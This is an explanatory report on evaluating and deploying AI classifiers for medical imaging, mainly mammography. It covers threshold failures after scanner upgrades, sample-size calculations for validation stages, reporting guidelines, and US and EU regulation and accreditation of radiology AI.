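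A hospital can easily rule out some causes of an alarm before acting on it. If it runs a fixed set of stored images through the whole system after every update, any change in their scores must come from the software, such as a skipped contrast step. If the scores stay the same, doctors can label a sample of recent images. For a condition that affects 30% of patients, 200 images would include about 60 cases, enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity. In breast cancer screening, 200 images would include only one or two cases, which is too few to detect such a drop.

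## What evidence is needed before and after deployment?

Two British studies of breast cancer screening show that a classifier can rank patients very well and still flag far too many for further tests. Both tested large systems built for mammography and trained on images from many sources. A CNN fine-tuned on a few hundred images has learned from much less variety, so it is unlikely to be more robust.

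### Two thresholds that did not transfer

De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia's AUC was 95%, but at the operating threshold the manufacturer had chosen in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

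The manufacturer then received 16,204 examinations from Grampian to set a new threshold, which revealed a second problem. Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the mammography machines, each at a different date. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine's software. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from 8% to 13% before the upgrade to 24% to 39% after it. The upgrade did not make the human readers less accurate.

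The upgrade can't explain most of the original excess, because only 10,256 of the 55,916 examinations came after it. Even if Mia flagged every one of these, it must also have flagged at least 35% of the earlier ones to reach 47.7% overall. The preset threshold was therefore wrong for these machines from the start. The machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

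Setting a separate threshold for each software version reduced Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0% on the 45,444 examinations not used to set the thresholds. The number of cancers it flagged fell from 298 to 277 out of 303, so the change avoided about 760 recalls for each additional cancer missed. The first human reader flagged 261 of the cancers and recalled 5.4% of the women.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on stored images of 115,973 women from five screening services. They then ran it on new images at 12 sites in London, where its output did not affect anyone's care. The AUC for individual breasts was 98% in both phases.

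However, the threshold came from data from around 2016. With that threshold, in late 2023, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one of the two London services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had aimed to keep the system's flag rate within two percentage points of the first reader's recall rate. After they adjusted the threshold, the system flagged 6.7% and 10%, and the readers recalled 4.7% at both services, so only one service met the target.

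The same model of mammography machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, may have contributed to both failures. On the stored English images, Google's system flagged 10.9% of women examined on that model and 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic machine. But human readers had also become more reluctant to recall women since 2016, and the mix of cases had changed.

A new threshold doesn't always solve the problem. University of St. Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026) describes a test of another commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. A single threshold flagged 18.6% of the mammograms. Using a separate threshold for each device reduced this to 12.7% and improved overall performance, but performance on one device remained poor.

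### Stages of evaluation

An external test that reported only the AUC would have missed the problem in Grampian and London. Other questions, such as whether patients live longer, can't be answered with stored images. A developer therefore needs several kinds of evidence. One reasonable order starts with the cheapest tests, so that a poor network fails before anyone has spent much on it.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Rough size |
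|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, split by patient | Whether the network works on new patients from the same source | Performance elsewhere; shortcuts that the source contains | 150 ill and 150 healthy patients |
| Locked model at external sites | How much performance varies between hospitals | Performance at one particular new hospital | 5 to 10 sites, with at least 100 ill and 100 healthy patients each |
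| Calibration and net benefit | Whether the probabilities are right and lead to better decisions than a simple policy | Whether doctors will act on them | At least 200 ill and 200 healthy patients |
| Subgroups | Large differences between groups | Small differences; groups that nobody recorded | 150 to 200 ill patients per group |
| Stress tests | Weaknesses that the developer thought of | All other weaknesses | About 300 images per test |
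| Silent running | Technical faults and the local rate of positive results | Effects on doctors and patients | At least 1,000 examinations per scanner type |
| Threshold setting | The local balance of missed cases and false alarms | Whether it will survive the next upgrade | About 200 ill patients |
| Prospective trial | Effects on patients and workload | Effects in a very different health system | From 1,000 to over 100,000 patients per group |
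| Monitoring | Changes in images, scores and accuracy | A quick answer about missed cases of a rare disease | Continuous |

Most of the sizes follow from simple formulas. To measure a proportion p to within ±d with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent cases. For a sensitivity of 90% measured to within 5 percentage points, this gives 138 ill patients, which the table rounds up to 150. If the disease is rare, a developer can save effort by adding extra ill patients to the sample, but then the sample can't show the predictive values, calibration or net benefit that the network would have in practice. Several images from one patient also don't count as several cases.

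### Testing at other hospitals

Before an external test, the developer should freeze the system's weights, image processing and threshold. If a hospital's results influence any of these choices, or the choice of which training run to report, the hospital is no longer a fully external test site.

The number of hospitals is at least as important as the number of images. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies with 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 89.0%, with a confidence interval of 85.8% to 91.5%. But the prediction interval, which estimates the AUC to expect in a new study, ran from 73.1% to 96.0%. Adding more women to the same 14 studies would hardly narrow it, because it mostly reflects real differences between them. (The studies also tested different AI systems, so the results of any single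 system may vary less.)

A similar calculation shows how many hospitals a developer needs. Suppose k hospitals each measure the AUC precisely, and their results have a standard deviation s. The 95% prediction interval for another hospital of the same kind is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is a factor from Student's t-distribution that grows when k is small. With s = 3 points, the interval is ±15 points after testing at three hospitals, ±9 after five and ±7 after ten. Testing at ten more hospitals would narrow it by less than one point. This is the reason for the five to ten sites in the table, although they are useful only if they differ in the ways that future hospitals will, for example in their scanners.

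Even very large studies can be too small for some subgroups. Kelly and colleagues had 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity in their stored data, but only 21 of them had cancer. That was too few to tell whether the system's sensitivity in this group was more than 5 percentage points below the first reader's.

They estimate that such a comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations looks too low. Screening in London detected 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate it would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations to find 150 to 200 cancers. Their estimate fits only if the study also counts cancers that appear in the years after the screening.

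Few developers of small classifiers can collect that many cases for every combination of age, sex and ethnicity. They can instead choose a few subgroups in advance where they have a specific reason to expect poor performance, such as pneumothorax patients without a chest drain.

Stress tests need fewer images because they compare each image with an altered version of itself. A developer could skip a processing step, crop out the lesion or add a text tag, then count how many decisions change. If none of 300 decisions changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n when none of n decisions changes. This limit applies only to the alteration tested.

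### Silent running and the local threshold

In silent running, the system processes a hospital's new images and stores its scores, but nobody uses them to treat patients. The London study did this for about eight weeks at each service. The first service examined 1,358 women before the adjustment, which was enough to measure the system's recall rate as 11.3%, within 1.7 percentage points, and to show clearly that it was too high.

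Sensitivity was much harder to measure because screening detected only 73 cancers over the whole period, 23 of them at the first service. These numbers are too small to reveal a moderate loss of sensitivity.

Preparing for and conducting silent running also reveals practical obstacles. Kelly and colleagues found that the national screening software could not receive AI results automatically and required a reason for each recall, which the AI system did not provide. Eight of the nine services they interviewed still relied on paper to manage mammogram reading.

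The two British studies used different methods to set a local threshold. The London team set its threshold to produce a target recall rate, which requires no diagnoses and works within weeks. This method, like matching scores by rank, fails if cancer has become more common.

In Grampian, the manufacturer used examinations with known outcomes, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. If a developer picks the threshold that detects 90% of 200 cancers, the true sensitivity will usually be within about 4 points of 90%. With 50 cancers, it could be off by 8 points. Few cancers were available from the period after the upgrade, so the team had to supply 35 extra cases for the second threshold. A hospital can combine the methods by using the recall rate to make a first correction, then checking that correction once enough diagnoses are known.

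### Do patients benefit?

Even a network with a good local threshold may not help patients. Doctors may ignore its warnings or trust its mistakes, and it may find cancers that would never have caused harm. To measure the effect on patients, researchers have to compare care with and without the network, preferably by assigning patients at random.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

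n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. To show that a system raises cancer detection from 5 to 6.5 per 1,000 women, a trial needs about 40,000 women per group. Interval cancers, which appear between two screenings, are a better measure of whether earlier detection matters. Showing a fall from 3 to 2.4 per 1,000 takes about 117,000 women per group. Common outcomes need far fewer patients. If 25% of patients with diabetic eye disease see a specialist too late, about 1,100 per group are enough to detect a fall to 20%.

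The strongest evidence in the review by Ciurescu and colleagues comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. AI-supported reading detected 29% more cancers than standard reading (confidence interval 9% to 51%) and required 44% fewer readings. When the reviewers combined MASAI with two other prospective studies, the increase in cancers detected was 13%, but the confidence interval ranged from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase.

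Five non-randomized studies gave a more precise average gain of 22%. The reviewers suspect that differences between the compared groups of women inflated this figure. That is possible, but the randomized result was even larger, so the figures don't demonstrate such a bias. The review covers literature up to the end of 2025, when results on interval cancers and deaths were not yet available.

Once a system is in use, the hospital should monitor the rate of positive results separately for each machine and software version. Suppose five machines do equal numbers of examinations, each with a recall rate of 10%, and an upgrade raises the rate on one of them to 30%. The overall rate rises only to 14%, which is easy to mistake for normal monthly variation.

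### External or local validation?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work developers should do in advance and how much each hospital should do itself. Youssef and colleagues stated one position in the title of a 2023 article, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. On this view, good results at other hospitals or in earlier years don't show that a model works at a given hospital now. The mammography studies support both points. The manufacturer's threshold failed in Grampian, and the threshold based on London's own 2016 data failed in 2023.

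The case for wide external validation is that most hospitals can't produce reliable evidence alone. A hospital that screens 5,000 women a year finds about 40 cancers, so it needs five years to collect 200. Equipment can change in that time, as in Grampian, where the machines were upgraded within a three-year period. De Vries and colleagues warn that many centers would struggle to gather enough data or lack the expertise to adjust a threshold.

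Small local tests can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose each hospital tests a network on 20 ill patients and accepts it if it detects at least 18. If the true sensitivity is 80%, about one hospital in five will accept the network anyway. If it is 90%, about one in three will reject it. Local testing would also miss a shortcut shared by all the images from one hospital.

External studies and local testing are more useful together than either is alone. Suppose external studies found an average sensitivity of 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals. A new hospital then measures 80% on 20 ill patients, with a standard error of 9 points. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of 87.6%, with a standard error of 4.4 points, about half that of the hospital's own measurement.

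This calculation assumes that the new hospital resembles those in the external studies. It would be misleading for a device like the one in St. Gallen on which the AI system gave unusually low scores. A hospital can check for such differences without diagnoses by comparing scores.

It makes sense to divide the testing between developers and hospitals according to what each can measure. Developers can gather enough ill patients to test discrimination, look for shortcuts and compare subgroups. A small hospital can check image processing, the distribution of scores and the rate of positive results within weeks, and repeat these checks after each upgrade. Measuring sensitivity and setting the local threshold are harder to assign, because they depend on local equipment but require more cases than a small hospital has. De Vries and colleagues suggest a national framework with representative datasets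 for setting thresholds, which would spare small hospitals much of this work.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Readers can judge such evidence only if researchers report it. Four guidelines are particularly relevant to medical image classifiers, and they treat calibration differently.

| Guideline | Intended for | Does it ask for calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM 2024 | AI studies in medical imaging | Not in an item of its own |
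| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome | Yes, it names calibration as a measure of performance |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Its focus is on sensitivity, specificity and similar measures |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use of AI systems in live clinical care | Its focus is on users, errors and safety |

Researchers who follow CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, explain how they divided the data and whether they kept images of the same patient together. They also report measures of uncertainty, tests on external data and an analysis of failures. Their papers should therefore reveal many of the problems that inflate test scores. But they can meet these requirements and still report only accuracy and AUC as measures of performance.

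TRIPOD+AI fills this gap. It mentions discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as aspects of performance, and recommends reporting confidence intervals and results for key subgroups. Researchers who want doctors to use a network's probabilities should follow it as well as CLAIM.

STARD-AI suits a network with a fixed threshold that returns a positive or negative result. DECIDE-AI applies later, when doctors start to work with the system. It covers how they used the system, when they disagreed with it and what went wrong. These details matter for small pilot studies that can't yet measure patients' outcomes.

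A study can follow a reporting guideline and still be unsound. For example, a team could satisfy the relevant item by fully describing a data split that leaks badly. Ciurescu and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of their review wrongly treated TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline, as a tool for judging the risk of bias.

### The rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health software as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Radiology software that helps detect or diagnose disease usually reaches the market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

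Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology products from the 510(k) procedure if their manufacturer already had clearance for a related product. In return, manufacturers would have had to monitor their products after sale, disclose information and offer training. The FDA refused in an order of September 17, 2026, according to a Chinese-language news report by 康 (2026), *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*. The agency found that Harrison.ai had not shown that review before sale was unnecessary. Four types of radiology AI still need a 510(k) submission, including software that detects cancer and software that alerts doctors to urgent findings.

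Manufacturers can, however, get permission for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

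A manufacturer could try to use such a plan to adjust thresholds for new scanner software. The plan would have to specify the adjustment method and the required test results in advance, so it would be harder to use for an upgrade with unforeseen effects.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) also proposes broader recommendations for AI devices, from design to monitoring. It includes an example of a model card, a short standardized summary of what a model does and how well it performs. The document appeared in January 2025 and was still a draft in July 2026. Manufacturers don't have to follow draft or final guidance, but final guidance shows what the agency expects. FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, the agency announced that AI guidance would be among its priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA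 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### The rules in the European Union

In the European Union, AI medical devices must comply with the medical device regulations and will also have to comply with the AI Act. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, describes AI-enabled medical devices as confirmed high-risk products under the Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include suitably representative data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and a statement of the system's accuracy, but it doesn't specifically require calibrated probabilities.

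These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned, and to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education from December 2, 2027 (DQS, *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*).

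Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay, but medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the device regulations, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. By contrast, the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act under which most AI requirements will come through machinery law, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device regulations the main framework for medical devices.

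Legal approval doesn't show that a system suits a particular hospital. Mia had a CE mark, which indicates compliance with the applicable EU rules, when it flagged almost half of the women in Grampian at its preset threshold.

### Accrediting hospitals

Someone therefore also has to check how hospitals use approved products. In a 2024 commentary, Mahmood and colleagues called for tests before clinical use, continuous quality control and training for users. But according to AHRA, a professional association for imaging managers, many organizations discover gaps in their testing and monitoring only after they start using AI.

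On December 1, 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced a program to accredit radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. The assessment will cover governance, security, technical integration, staff training, local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring, and facilities will have to keep an inventory of their AI products. The program will also include some AI products that the FDA doesn't regulate as medical devices.

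The American College of Radiology (ACR) bases its accreditation program on a practice standard it developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The standard explains how to choose AI products, evaluate them before use and monitor them afterward. ACR already recognizes facilities that attest to following the rules of ARCH-AI, a program launched in 2024. ACR's *Site Attestation Information* requires a documented process for local experts to assess each model on local data before long-term use. Accreditation adds an independent assessment.

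Local testing could be the hardest requirement for a small hospital to meet. ACR also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that tracks how AI products perform over time and is meant to be equally accessible to small and rural practices. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were preparing to join. Such a registry could show that a scanner upgrade had disrupted the same product at several hospitals long before any one of them had enough cases to be sure.

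ACR also offers a calculator that predicts an AI product's errors from the local prevalence of a disease. But in Grampian the main problem was a threshold that didn't suit the machines, and prevalence alone could not have predicted that.
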